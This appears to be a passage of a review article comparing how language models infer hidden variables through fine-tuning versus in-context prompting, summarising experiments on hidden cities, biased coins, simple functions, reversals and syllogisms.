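# Inductive out-of-context reasoning compared with in-context learning of the same hidden variable

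## Two ways to learn a hidden variable from the same examples

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to infer a fact from evidence spread across many training examples, none of which states it, and to use that fact later without the examples in the prompt. The fact might be the bias of a coin, where each example is a single toss, or the identity of an unnamed city, where each example gives its distance from another place. A value like this, which affects every example but is stated in none, is called a latent or hidden variable.

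Someone can also put all the same examples in a model's prompt and ask it about the latent variable. Researchers disagree about whether training or prompting better lets a model find that variable. This matters in practice because trying a prompt takes little time or compute, and people may be tempted to treat what a model infers from a prompt as a guide to what it would learn in training.

### Weights, fine-tuning and the prompt

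A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow a given text. It does this using numbers called weights. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has eight billion of them. Developers set the weights through pretraining, a long first round of training on an enormous body of text. By the end of pretraining, the weights store whatever the model has learned about subjects such as geography, arithmetic and French cooking. Both ways of learning a hidden variable start with a pretrained model.

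Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a new and much smaller set of documents. For each document, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. If the right answer is −7 and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. It usually handles documents in batches, but the model processes each document separately, so it can connect two documents only through changes to its weights. After fine-tuning, the model retains these changes but no longer has access to the documents.

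In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The examples go into the prompt before the question, and the model reads them all together. Each worked example is called a shot, so a 200-shot prompt contains 200 of them. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, limits the number of examples. Nothing carries over to the next prompt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens to a loss of long-term memory. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison is good, but experiments of this kind often require the model to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

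### The latent variable, the documents and the questions

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced inductive out-of-context reasoning. Its formal set-up has three parts.

- z is the latent variable.
- D is a set of training documents, drawn at random from a process that depends on z. Each document is an indirect observation of z.
- Q is a set of test questions, drawn from a different process that also depends on z. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can do well on them only by having learned z.

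For the unnamed city, z is "Paris", D is a set of statements about distances, and Q includes a question about which food is common there. D contains nothing about food, so answering that question requires both z and knowledge from pretraining.

Write θ for the weights before fine-tuning and θ′ for the weights after fine-tuning on D. The two routes then produce an answer from

- P(answer | question), computed with θ′, for fine-tuning;
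- P(answer | D, question), computed with θ, for in-context learning.

In the fine-tuned case, the documents have changed the model's weights but are absent from the prompt at test time, which is why the reasoning is called "out of context".

### One function, learned both ways

One of the nineteen simple functions that Treutlein and colleagues had models learn was f(n) = n − 11. Here z is the rule "subtract 11", which no document contained. Each document gave an input-output pair, such as (4, −7) or (20, 9), in a few lines of Python that printed the function's value at some input, with that value as the correct response. The function's name was a random six-letter string instead of f, so that it would not reveal the rule.

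The pair (4, −7) fits n − 11, but it also fits −n − 3 and 1 − 2n. Adding the pair (20, 9) rules out the last two, which would give −23 and −39. If f is a straight line, the two pairs determine it, because the slope is (9 − (−7)) / (20 − 4) = 1 and the line of slope 1 through (4, −7) is n − 11. If f can be nonlinear, other rules still fit, such as n − 11 + (n − 4)(n − 20), which equals n − 11 at both inputs and differs everywhere else. More pairs would rule that one out too, but some contrived alternative always remains, so a learner that settles on n − 11 is relying on a preference for simple rules as well as on the data.

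A model can instead be fine-tuned on the pairs as separate documents. The first document makes −7 a likelier response to f(4), and the second makes 9 a likelier response to f(20). A change to the weights that only associates −7 with f(4) lowers the loss on one document, whereas a change that associates f with subtracting 11 lowers it on every document about f. The procedure doesn't require the second kind of change, so whether training produces it is an empirical question. In practice, two documents would be far too few. Treutlein and colleagues used about thirteen documents for each input of each function. After training, the tester asks the model what function f computes without showing it any pairs.

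The in-context version puts both pairs in one prompt, followed by the same question. The model can compare the pairs directly and notice that 4 goes to −7 and 20 goes to 9, a drop of 11 each time. This version is clearly easier for a human, and it would be natural to expect the same for a model.

In both cases, the correct response is a one-line Python definition, `lambda n: n - 11`. The researchers scored such responses by running the code on a range of inputs, so an unusual but equivalent definition would also pass.

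### What counts as having learned it

There are several things one could ask a model about f, and they don't all test the same ability.

The simplest test is to ask the model for another example in the same form as the training documents, such as the value of f(50), which is 39. A correct answer shows that the model can continue the pattern, but not that it can state what the pattern is.

A reflection question asks for the latent variable itself, such as "What function does f compute?" or "What is the probability that this coin lands heads?" The fine-tuning documents in *Connecting the Dots* include no such questions, so a fine-tuned model that answers one correctly has stated a latent variable that its training only required it to use.

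A downstream question does not ask for the latent variable directly, but can be answered only by using it. For example, a model might be asked for n when f(n) = −30. The answer is −19, which appears in neither of the two pairs above. In the city example, the food question is a downstream question. A model that can use a value but cannot state it might in principle pass downstream questions while failing reflection questions.

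Whether a question counts as downstream depends on the training set. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models on compositions and sums of eight of the nineteen functions, including n − 11, because they found questions about these combinations too hard for the models otherwise. A question about composing n − 11 is therefore part of the training task. Inverting n − 11 is still a downstream question, because no training document included that task.

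A model can do better on the other two kinds of question without being better at prediction. On three of the study's five tasks, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was no better than its predecessor GPT-3.5 at predicting held-out examples of the training kind, but it scored higher on the reflection and downstream questions.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "n − 11" to the reflection question 40% of the time. That could be good evidence that it has learned f. But models give some answers more often than others, and one that has just trained on nineteen arithmetic functions may offer the same few definitions whatever name the question contains. The 40% should therefore be compared with a baseline, which is the score the model would get without having learned the latent variable.

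The model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline because it often declines to answer questions about a function it hasn't seen. Its score is then close to zero, so almost any higher score looks like learning.

For most of their questions Treutlein and colleagues used a tougher comparison, which amounts to shuffling the names. They kept the target answer, "n − 11", and asked the fine-tuned model about other functions. If it says "n − 11" 40% of the time there as well, it has a favourite answer and no knowledge of f in particular. If it says so only 5% of the time, the name f is making the difference. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

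A model that knows the nineteen functions but not which name goes with which would give the correct definition an average probability of 1/19, or about 5%, because its probabilities for the nineteen definitions add up to 1 for any name. A model that sometimes responds with irrelevant text would average less, which makes the baseline easier to beat.

The right baseline depends on the question. In a multiple-choice question about cities, a model may favor Paris simply because Paris is famous. The untrained model is a sensible baseline here because it does answer when the options are listed, and its answers show this preference.

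Fine-tuning and prompting can also fail in different ways, which complicates the comparison. In one task in *Connecting the Dots*, models had to infer variables whose values were all 0 or 1, so guessing is right half the time. Fine-tuned models often gave responses of the wrong type, which could push their scores below 50% even where they had learned something. Prompted models tended to get the format right and then guess, scoring about 50%. Raw scores would have unfairly favored prompting, so for the overall comparison the researchers counted only responses in a valid format.

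### Where the name comes from

The term "out-of-context" predates the inductive experiments. It appears in the title of a workshop abstract, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, and Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) explain the choice in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*. They trained models on definitions linking made-up names to famous people and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about those names. They chose the term because the definitions influenced the answers without ever appearing in the context of the questions, and to avoid confusion with in-context learning.

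Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*. They define it as reasoning in which a training document influences a model's response to a prompt, although only a sophisticated reader would notice the link between the document and the prompt.

Owain Evans, who worked on both that paper and *Connecting the Dots*, wrote the current short definition. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer and reading list, defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires "non-trivial reasoning" without the steps of that reasoning appearing in its context window. The steps may instead take place during training, or inside the model as it computes its response.

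Evans's definition depends on where the reasoning steps are, while the set-up with z, D and Q depends on where the examples are. The two usually agree, but they differ when a model has all the pairs in its prompt and must answer without writing out any reasoning. Read literally, Evans's definition would count this case as out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues call it in-context learning, a more useful classification for comparing training with prompting.

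### Induction and deduction

Out-of-context reasoning includes deduction as well as induction. Evans's example of deduction is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to combine her birth year, 1989, with the fact that Camilo José Cela won that year, without writing down the intermediate step. Berglund and colleagues did something similar with invented facts, training a model on documents stating that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, and the right response was in German. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, uses a simpler test, in which a model sees a < b and b < c only in training and has to evaluate a < c.

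In all of these, the training documents state the premises explicitly, and the conclusion follows with certainty from a couple of them. If one of those premises is missing, the conclusion cannot be deduced. Induction instead draws a probable conclusion from many examples. No single toss shows that a coin is biased, and losing any one toss hardly matters.

The latent variable can also be a behaviour, rather than a number or a place. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts it as inductive reasoning when a model trains on examples of a behaviour and can then describe that behaviour. In one such result listed by Evans, a model trained on risky financial choices, with no mention of risk in the data, later described itself as "risk-loving".

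The distinction matters because some of the best-known evidence in favour of prompting comes from deduction over stated facts. A model could be poor at combining two statements from separate training documents and still be good at learning a pattern that runs through thousands of documents.

### The question and three views of it

Treutlein and colleagues provide the main evidence that a model can learn a latent variable through training that it misses when the same examples are in its prompt. In their study, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 outscored prompted GPT-3.5 on all five tasks. In contrast, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models usually generalise more flexibly from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same examples. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the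 Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, treat the two as different learning algorithms, which can reach similar accuracy on the same examples while favouring different patterns in them.

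## The view that training can find what a prompt misses

The case for training rests largely on *Connecting the Dots*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. Most of the study tests whether fine-tuned models can infer a latent variable at all, and the comparison with prompting is a side experiment. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 could often name the hidden city after training on scattered distances, but did no better than its baseline with up to 200 of those distances in its prompt. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since superseded, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what current models do.

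### The five tasks

In Locations, the latent variables are the identities of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each replaced by a label such as "City 50337". A training document gives the distance or the compass direction between a labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 km away. Without that minimum, a single document placing City 50337 a few kilometres from Versailles would nearly reveal the answer. Treutlein and colleagues also added random noise of up to 200 km to each distance, so that a model couldn't match it to a figure remembered from pretraining. To answer the test questions, the model must identify the country, the city and a common local food.

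Coins involves four made-up coins. Two are fair, one is biased towards heads and one is equally biased towards tails. The biased coins land on their more likely side 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% of the time in the other half. Each document reports a single toss, sometimes indirectly, for example by printing whether a bet on heads succeeded. Some test questions ask only which way a coin is biased, while a harder one asks whether its bias is 0.7 or 0.8.

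The function n − 11 comes from the Functions task, whose other functions are similarly simple, such as 3n + 2 or the remainder when n is divided by 2.

In the Mixture of Functions task, the functions have no names for the model to attach a rule to. For each training run, the researchers picked two functions from a list of five, and each document shows three input-output pairs from one of the two. One document might show 10 becoming 9 and 4 becoming 3, and the next might show 10 becoming 30. No document mentions that there are two functions. After training, the model has to pick exactly those two from the list of five.

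Parity Learning uses eight variables with random five-letter names, four of them equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document states whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even, and the same variable can appear more than once in a sum. Suppose A + B + B + C is odd. The two Bs cancel, so exactly one of A and C equals 1, but other documents are needed to determine which. Computer scientists have long studied parity as a hard case for learning algorithms. The answer to each test question is either a variable's value or something that depends on it, such as the value divided by 3 or the branch of a short program that will run.

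### How the prompt comparison worked

For the in-context runs, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning it on the tasks, 10, 100 or 200 training documents followed by the same test questions. Each document kept its original form, a user message followed by the correct reply, so a 200-shot prompt was a conversation of 401 messages ending with the test question. The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

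The researchers gave the prompted model some help. For most questions about City 50337, the prompt contained only documents about that city. The researchers made these documents as informative as possible by comparing the city with the most populous of the known cities. For a question about one function, the prompt contained only pairs from that function. On Locations and Parity Learning, the researchers tried all three prompt sizes and reported the best score.

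The fine-tuned models had trained on far more documents. The table gives the number relevant to a single test question and the versions of GPT-3.5 used for each method. OpenAI's four-digit release codes stand for June 2023 (0613), November 2023 (1106) and January 2024 (0125).

| Task | Relevant training documents | Version fine-tuned | Version prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | about 5,000 | 0125 | 0125 |
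| Coins | 1,500 | 1106 | not stated |
| Functions | about 5,000 | 0613 | 0125 |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | 0613 | 0125 |
| Parity Learning | 32,000 | 0125 | not stated |

### Where the prompt failed

On Locations, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 named the hidden city 56% of the time on average when asked an open question. It also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food in a five-way choice where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. Prompted GPT-3.5 didn't beat its baseline on these questions. For the multiple-choice ones, the baseline is the same model with no documents, so including 200 distances and directions in the prompt didn't measurably improve its answers.

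The fine-tuned models' knowledge of the cities was uneven, though. They predicted distances to faraway cities they hadn't trained on with an average error of 283 km, but did worse on cities less than 2,000 km away. The researchers suspect that the models did poorly at producing distances outside their usual range. A model might name Paris correctly and still misjudge its distance from Brussels.

On Parity Learning, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of about 80% to the correct value of a variable, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompted model could not do the training task, which was to predict whether a new sum was odd or even, so it had failed to learn the values rather than learned them and failed to state or use them.

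How badly the prompted model failed on this task is less clear. Treutlein and colleagues put its overall performance close to 60%, but also report that it fell below its baseline on almost every kind of question. These results are hard to reconcile, because shuffling the names in a question with two possible answers should give a baseline of about 50%. Either way, fine-tuning did better overall.

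For Coins, the researchers report in one sentence that in-context learning essentially failed, without breaking the result down by question. Fine-tuning was not very impressive either. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat its baseline at identifying which way a coin was biased, but it couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one.

When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every fine-tuned model preferred 0.8, including those trained on coins with a bias of 0.7. Those trained on a bias of 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and this difference was consistent enough for the researchers to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly from their probabilities. The weights therefore held some information about the size of the bias, but someone who asked one of these models would have got "0.8" either way.

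### Where the prompt worked, but less well

Prompted GPT-3.5 did learn something on Functions. It beat its baseline on every kind of question, although fine-tuning did better overall.

The fine-tuned models' scores varied widely between functions. The models defined n − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign that they could define n + 5. They often answered n + 1, n + 2 or n + 3 instead, which suggests they had learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. The researchers have no firm explanation for why the models did so much better on n − 1.

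To check whether the fine-tuned models succeeded only because functions like these are so common in pretraining data, the researchers trained more models on additions and subtractions with constants of up to 1,000. These models could define functions such as n + 883. The researchers didn't run the prompted version of this experiment, to save money, so the result supports the claim that training works but doesn't show that a prompt would have done worse.

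Function composition was an exception to the general pattern. Prompted GPT-3.5 did better than fine-tuned GPT-3.5 at giving the result of applying one function and then another, even though the fine-tuned models had been trained on about 16,000 documents that composed eight of the functions. On functions outside that group, the fine-tuned models beat their baseline by only 6%. The prompts contained only plain input-output pairs, because adding composed examples hadn't helped in early trials.

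A prompted model might have an advantage here because it can sometimes look up an intermediate value. For g(f(5)), the prompt may contain the pair for f(5). But lookup should work better with 200 pairs than with 10, and the prompted scores on the test questions stayed roughly level as the number of pairs grew. It is also possible that fine-tuning on one value at a time makes a function easy to evaluate but awkward to combine with another.

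On Mixture of Functions, prompted GPT-3.5 beat its baseline on most questions, but its scores fell as the prompt grew from 30 pairs to 600, at three pairs per document. Fine-tuned models did better overall, but their absolute scores were still low. A random choice of two functions from five would be right one time in ten.

Across the five tasks, increasing the number of shots from 10 to 200 improved results little or not at all. On Functions, the model's predictions of new values improved slightly between 10 and 100 shots and then stopped improving. The researchers conclude that the small number of examples did not cause the poor in-context results. This is reasonable for up to 200 shots, but extending it to thousands assumes that the scores would have stayed flat.

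### Did the model work out the value during training?

Treutlein and colleagues conclude from the prompted model's failures that the tasks are hard and that simple pattern matching is unlikely to solve them. That seems right for GPT-3.5 when it has to answer immediately. But the failures are weaker evidence that the tasks themselves are hard, since a person could work out most of the functions by hand from a few input-output pairs.

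The other conclusion concerns when the inference takes place. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers that City 50337 is Paris. Training may already have linked the label to Paris, so the model only has to recall that link when asked. Alternatively, training may have stored many separate distances, which the model recalls when asked about the city. It would then have to combine them within a forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next token.

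The researchers think the value was probably learned during training. Their argument is roughly that a model working from stored distances has to recall them and then combine them. When the prompt lists all the distances, the model only has to combine them, and GPT-3.5 still couldn't. It should do no better with distances from memory, where some would be missing or garbled. The fine-tuned model did have the answer, so they infer that the distances were combined during training.

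In the 2026 primer, Evans says more cautiously that in certain cases of inductive reasoning, some aspect of the reasoning "could be said ...", as the model learns a way to compress the data.

The argument is good, but it assumes that fine-tuning left the model's ability to combine distances unchanged. The GPT-3.5 that failed with distances in its prompt had no special practice with them, while the fine-tuned model had processed 25,225 documents about distances. This may have made it better at working out a location from distances, whether they came from training or from the prompt. A fairly small experiment could check this by giving a model fine-tuned on the five cities a prompt with distances for a sixth. If it still can't name the sixth city, practice with distances doesn't explain the fine-tuned model's success.

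The argument is also weaker for some tasks. On Functions and Mixture of Functions, prompted GPT-3.5 beat its baseline, so it could infer a rule from examples in a forward pass at least some of the time. A fine-tuned model might have done the same with remembered pairs, which leaves only the gap between the two scores as evidence for learning during training. That evidence is missing on composition, where prompting did better. The argument is therefore most convincing for Locations and Parity Learning, where the prompted model seems to have learned almost nothing from the examples. It probably holds for Coins too, though with less detail to support it.

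More direct evidence comes from looking inside a model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reran the fine-tuning half of Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They could often replace the fine-tuning with a single trained vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity wherever the codename appeared. With the vector added, the model could answer test questions about the hidden city or function.

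It is hard to see how one fixed vector could store thousands of separate distances. It could much more easily represent a concept the model already has from pretraining, such as "Tokyo". The result shows that a model can learn the hidden value itself through training, as Treutlein and colleagues supposed, but it doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 worked the same way.

### Was the comparison fair?

Treutlein and colleagues raise the most obvious objection themselves. They chose the tasks and questions to demonstrate inductive out-of-context reasoning, and they made no particular effort to improve the prompts. They therefore find it "less surprising" that in-context learning did worse, and they say explicitly that they are not suggesting training will beat prompting in general.

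The details of the study show how much this could matter. The researchers used famous cities because, in their trials, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 mistook the hidden city of Ankara for Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They wrote the documents for the other tasks mostly as Python code because that had improved performance in early experiments. For the open-ended question about a coin's bias, they tried many phrasings and kept one that seemed to work slightly better.

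These choices are sensible in a study testing whether an ability exists. Some of them may also have helped the prompted model, since a model biased towards famous cities will show that bias whether the distances are in its weights or in its prompt. But the researchers adjusted the conditions until fine-tuning worked, and they made no comparable search for a better prompt. A short explanation of the task, or a plain list of distances instead of 200 separate exchanges, might have raised the prompted scores, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

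The use of different GPT-3.5 versions is probably less of a problem than it looks. On Functions and Mixture of Functions, the researchers fine-tuned the June 2023 version but prompted the January 2024 one, because the older version's context window was too small for 200 examples. Differences between the versions could explain part of the gap on those tasks, but the prompted model was the newer one, which if anything should have helped it. On Locations, where prompting failed outright, the researchers used the same version for both methods, so a mismatch can't explain that failure. For Coins and Parity Learning, it is unclear from the published details whether the versions differed.

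A better model might have changed the result more. In early trials, prompting worked consistently better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, though the researchers did not publish those scores. They also tested GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on part of Locations. With documents in its prompt, GPT-4o beat prompted GPT-3.5 at predicting distances and answering open questions about the cities, but it did worse than fine-tuned GPT-4. Fine-tuned GPT-4 also did much better than fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

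So the gap on Locations was not limited to one weak model. But the evidence is thin. It covers a single task, omits the multiple-choice questions because of cost, and compares two different models.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with in-context learning by averaging the scores on all the test questions within each task, which they call a crude measure. Fine-tuning had the higher average on all five tasks, but the averages depend on which questions the researchers happened to include. A version of Functions with more composition questions would have been more favorable to in-context learning.

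### What newer models add

No one appears to have published a rerun of the whole comparison on newer models. Evans's March 2026 reading list includes only four works on inductive out-of-context reasoning, one of which is *Connecting the Dots*. Existing work covers only one side of the comparison or the other.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on Parity Learning. Both beat their baselines after training on twelve times as many examples as GPT-3.5 had received. The 8B model was better at stating the variables' values, and the 70B model was better at some of the questions that required using them.

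With Gemma, the results depended on which layers were trained. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When they applied it to all the model's layers, Gemma learned almost nothing it could use on the Functions and Locations test questions. When they applied it to one well-chosen layer, accuracy on the function 3n + 2 was high, and the model made some progress on Tokyo. They think training a single layer probably worked better because it avoided overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to learn anything general from them.

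With the same data and the same model, one ordinary way of fine-tuning produced almost no inductive reasoning and another produced a good deal, so the original result may not extend to every fine-tuning method. Someone who had tried only the all-layer method and compared it with prompting might well have concluded that prompting was better at finding a latent variable. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say which features of it helped GPT-3.5.

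Newer models do quite well with prompting on tasks that resemble Coins. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models often start with a skewed expectation about a coin, but when the prompt contains enough tosses, they broadly revise it as they should. The tosses even outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) followed the process in seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each toss, they read off the probability the model gave to heads on the next one. For an observer who starts out thinking every bias equally likely, the ideal answer after h heads in t tosses is (1 + h)/(2 + t), so 75 heads in 100 tosses give 76/102, or about 0.745.

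The models' predictions for the three coins diverged as the number of tosses grew, more clearly in larger models. Small models' predictions tended to stay too close to 50%, while large models' predictions often overshot towards 0 or 1, much as the fine-tuned GPT models had exaggerated the biases of their coins. A prompt can evidently convey which way a coin is biased. However, these coins were much easier to tell apart than coins with biases of 0.7 and 0.8, and nobody asked the models to state the bias.

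Models show a similar improvement on simple arithmetic rules. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to infer the extra step of adding 1 from sums whose given answers were all one too high. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, were nearly perfect after eight examples, and every model in the experiment improved with more examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested other altered rules of arithmetic and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while two very small Qwen models learned nothing from the prompt. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it could work through the examples, which GPT-3.5 was not allowed to do.

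Newer models have clearly improved on GPT-3.5, which gained little from extra prompt examples on Functions. Yet all these experiments test whether a model can continue a pattern, which corresponds to the training task in Treutlein and colleagues' study. They don't test whether the same models could write down the rule or answer a question that depends on it. They also can't show whether the gap has closed, because none of them includes a fine-tuned model that learned the same rule from separate documents.

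Results from one prompted model may also not generalise to others. Ghosh and colleagues taught a range of models the patterns of an artificial language, either by fine-tuning or with up to 32 examples in a prompt. Fine-tuned models of different sizes and families could reach a similar level, but prompted results varied widely, even within a single family. If inductive tasks behave in the same way, GPT-3.5's prompted scores don't reliably predict how other models would perform with the same documents.

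## The view that the prompt generalises better than training

The best evidence that prompting generalises better comes from experiments with invented facts. A model that reads such facts in its prompt can usually reverse or combine them, while a model fine-tuned on the same facts often can't. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the whole dataset in its prompt, then tested it on statements that followed from the facts but weren't in the data.

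For the largest datasets, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents. Many documents repeated the same facts, and very long prompts made the model less accurate. The prompted model therefore never had more information than the fine-tuned one, and sometimes had much less.

For nearly all the tests, the researchers drew up a fixed set of possible answers without showing it to the model. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each one and counted the most probable as the model's answer.

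### Reversals and syllogisms

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". Lukas Berglund and others named this failure the reversal curse in 2023, and Lampinen and colleagues reused their dataset of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In training, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while other celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate examples. The test described a celebrity from the first group, and the model had to choose the right name from four options.

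Gemini chose the right name almost every time with the dataset in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning. The untrained model scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so fine-tuning left the model worse than chance. The researchers explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description, whatever the description said. The near-zero score is therefore evidence of a strong habit and doesn't show how much the model knew about the right celebrity.

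A follow-up by Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, addressed this problem. They also trained the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce randomly chosen names from the dataset, so that it had practice with all of them. The model then had to write the right name itself. It still failed after ordinary fine-tuning, even with 16 attempts at each question, and prompting gave the best results.

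The advantage was smaller on 100 nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may have lowered the prompted model's accuracy, which also fell considerably on the celebrity test when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with nonsense.

The researchers also trained the model on 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." They then tested whether it would pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp. The fine-tuned model beat chance, but the prompted model did much better. They suspect that word association explains some of the fine-tuned model's success. A model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without following the logic, but this shortcut fails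 for most kinds of syllogism.

### A larger body of knowledge

Real knowledge is more connected than a list of celebrities. To imitate those connections, Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. They then wrote 2,200 short documents about this world, loosely in the style of Wikipedia.

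The prompted model did better than the fine-tuned one on reversals and syllogisms, and slightly better even on rephrased facts from the documents. But this time the fine-tuned model beat chance on reversals. The researchers think other facts helped it. If the documents say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything.

A later experiment supports that explanation. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on two versions of a similar hierarchy. Ordinary training produced fairly good results on reversals when strong associations of this kind were available, but performance dropped when the researchers weakened them.

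The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only one fact, the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else, and the prompt helped very little. The dataset's size suggests that it was one of those the researchers cut to an eighth. If so, some prompts may have left out that one fact, which would make the prompted model look worse than it was.

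The advantage also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some of the tests, including syllogisms. A model has to be fairly good at using a long prompt for prompting to work better, which may be one reason GPT-3.5 did so badly with 200 distances in its prompt.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion from information in its prompt but not from its weights, it can write the conclusion down and then be trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. They gave a model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals, so that "trillips are taller than zax" would yield "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the whole dataset together with one document, and asked what followed from that document given the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on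 the original data plus these inferences, and tested it with no documents in the prompt.

This largely removed the disadvantage of fine-tuning. On the celebrity reversals, the model did about as well as with the dataset in its prompt. On the hierarchy, it often did better than the prompted model, and it improved even on rephrased training facts. The method also helped the smaller Flash-8B.

It is less clear that the model became better at generalising. Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate sets of facts and added inferences to the training data for only one. The added inferences improved performance on that set's reversals that no other facts supported, but the researchers think this was mostly because the added text contained the test questions. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning, so it had apparently memorised more conclusions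 without learning to draw new ones.

The remedy also works only if the prompted model can make the inference. GPT-3.5 could not identify City 50337 from the distances in its prompt, so it could not have supplied "City 50337 is Paris" as extra training data.

The format of the added text also matters. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), working independently of the DeepMind group, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 75 invented news items, one of which defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and asked questions such as what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is. The smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt. Larger models did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. After training on questions and answers they had written about the news, the larger models came close to their prompted scores in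 mathematics and coding.

But when Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer in the training text, the benefit almost disappeared. They call this "contextual shadowing". With the news in its context, the model could predict the answer easily, so the loss was small and provided little signal for changing the weights.

### Why training might miss what the prompt reveals

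*Latent learning* offers a general explanation. It uses "latent" to describe information that a training example contains but the training task doesn't call for, which is different from a latent variable. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" a more likely continuation of "Plato taught", but it doesn't make "Plato" a more likely answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", although the sentence contains that answer too. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it for either task.

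Their clearest test used codebooks that each match 40 input symbols with output symbols. The models trained on full definitions of the codebooks and on messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a training message. The trained models could recite these definitions and could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but they almost always failed to encode them without it. They improved greatly when the researchers added a way to put the relevant training document back in the prompt.

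Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found something similar on four sets of reversals, including the celebrities and the two nonsense datasets from Lampinen and colleagues. Ordinary training to predict the next token gave accuracy near 0% on all four. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B so that it sometimes had to fill in the name that came first in a sentence from the rest of it, accuracy rose to 45% on the celebrities and 17% on the nonsense comparisons. If the model never had to fill in that name, accuracy went back to 0%.

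### Hidden patterns in sums, code and logic

All these experiments concern facts stated in the training data. An earlier study, *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024), also favoured prompting, and its tasks are closer to learning a hidden variable. The models were given problems with a shortcut that no example pointed out. In one task, the model completes sums such as (2 + 3) + (−1 − 4 + 5) × (10 + 6 + 2 − 8). The bracket before the multiplication sign always equals 0, so the model can skip the multiplication and work out only the first bracket, which here gives 5.

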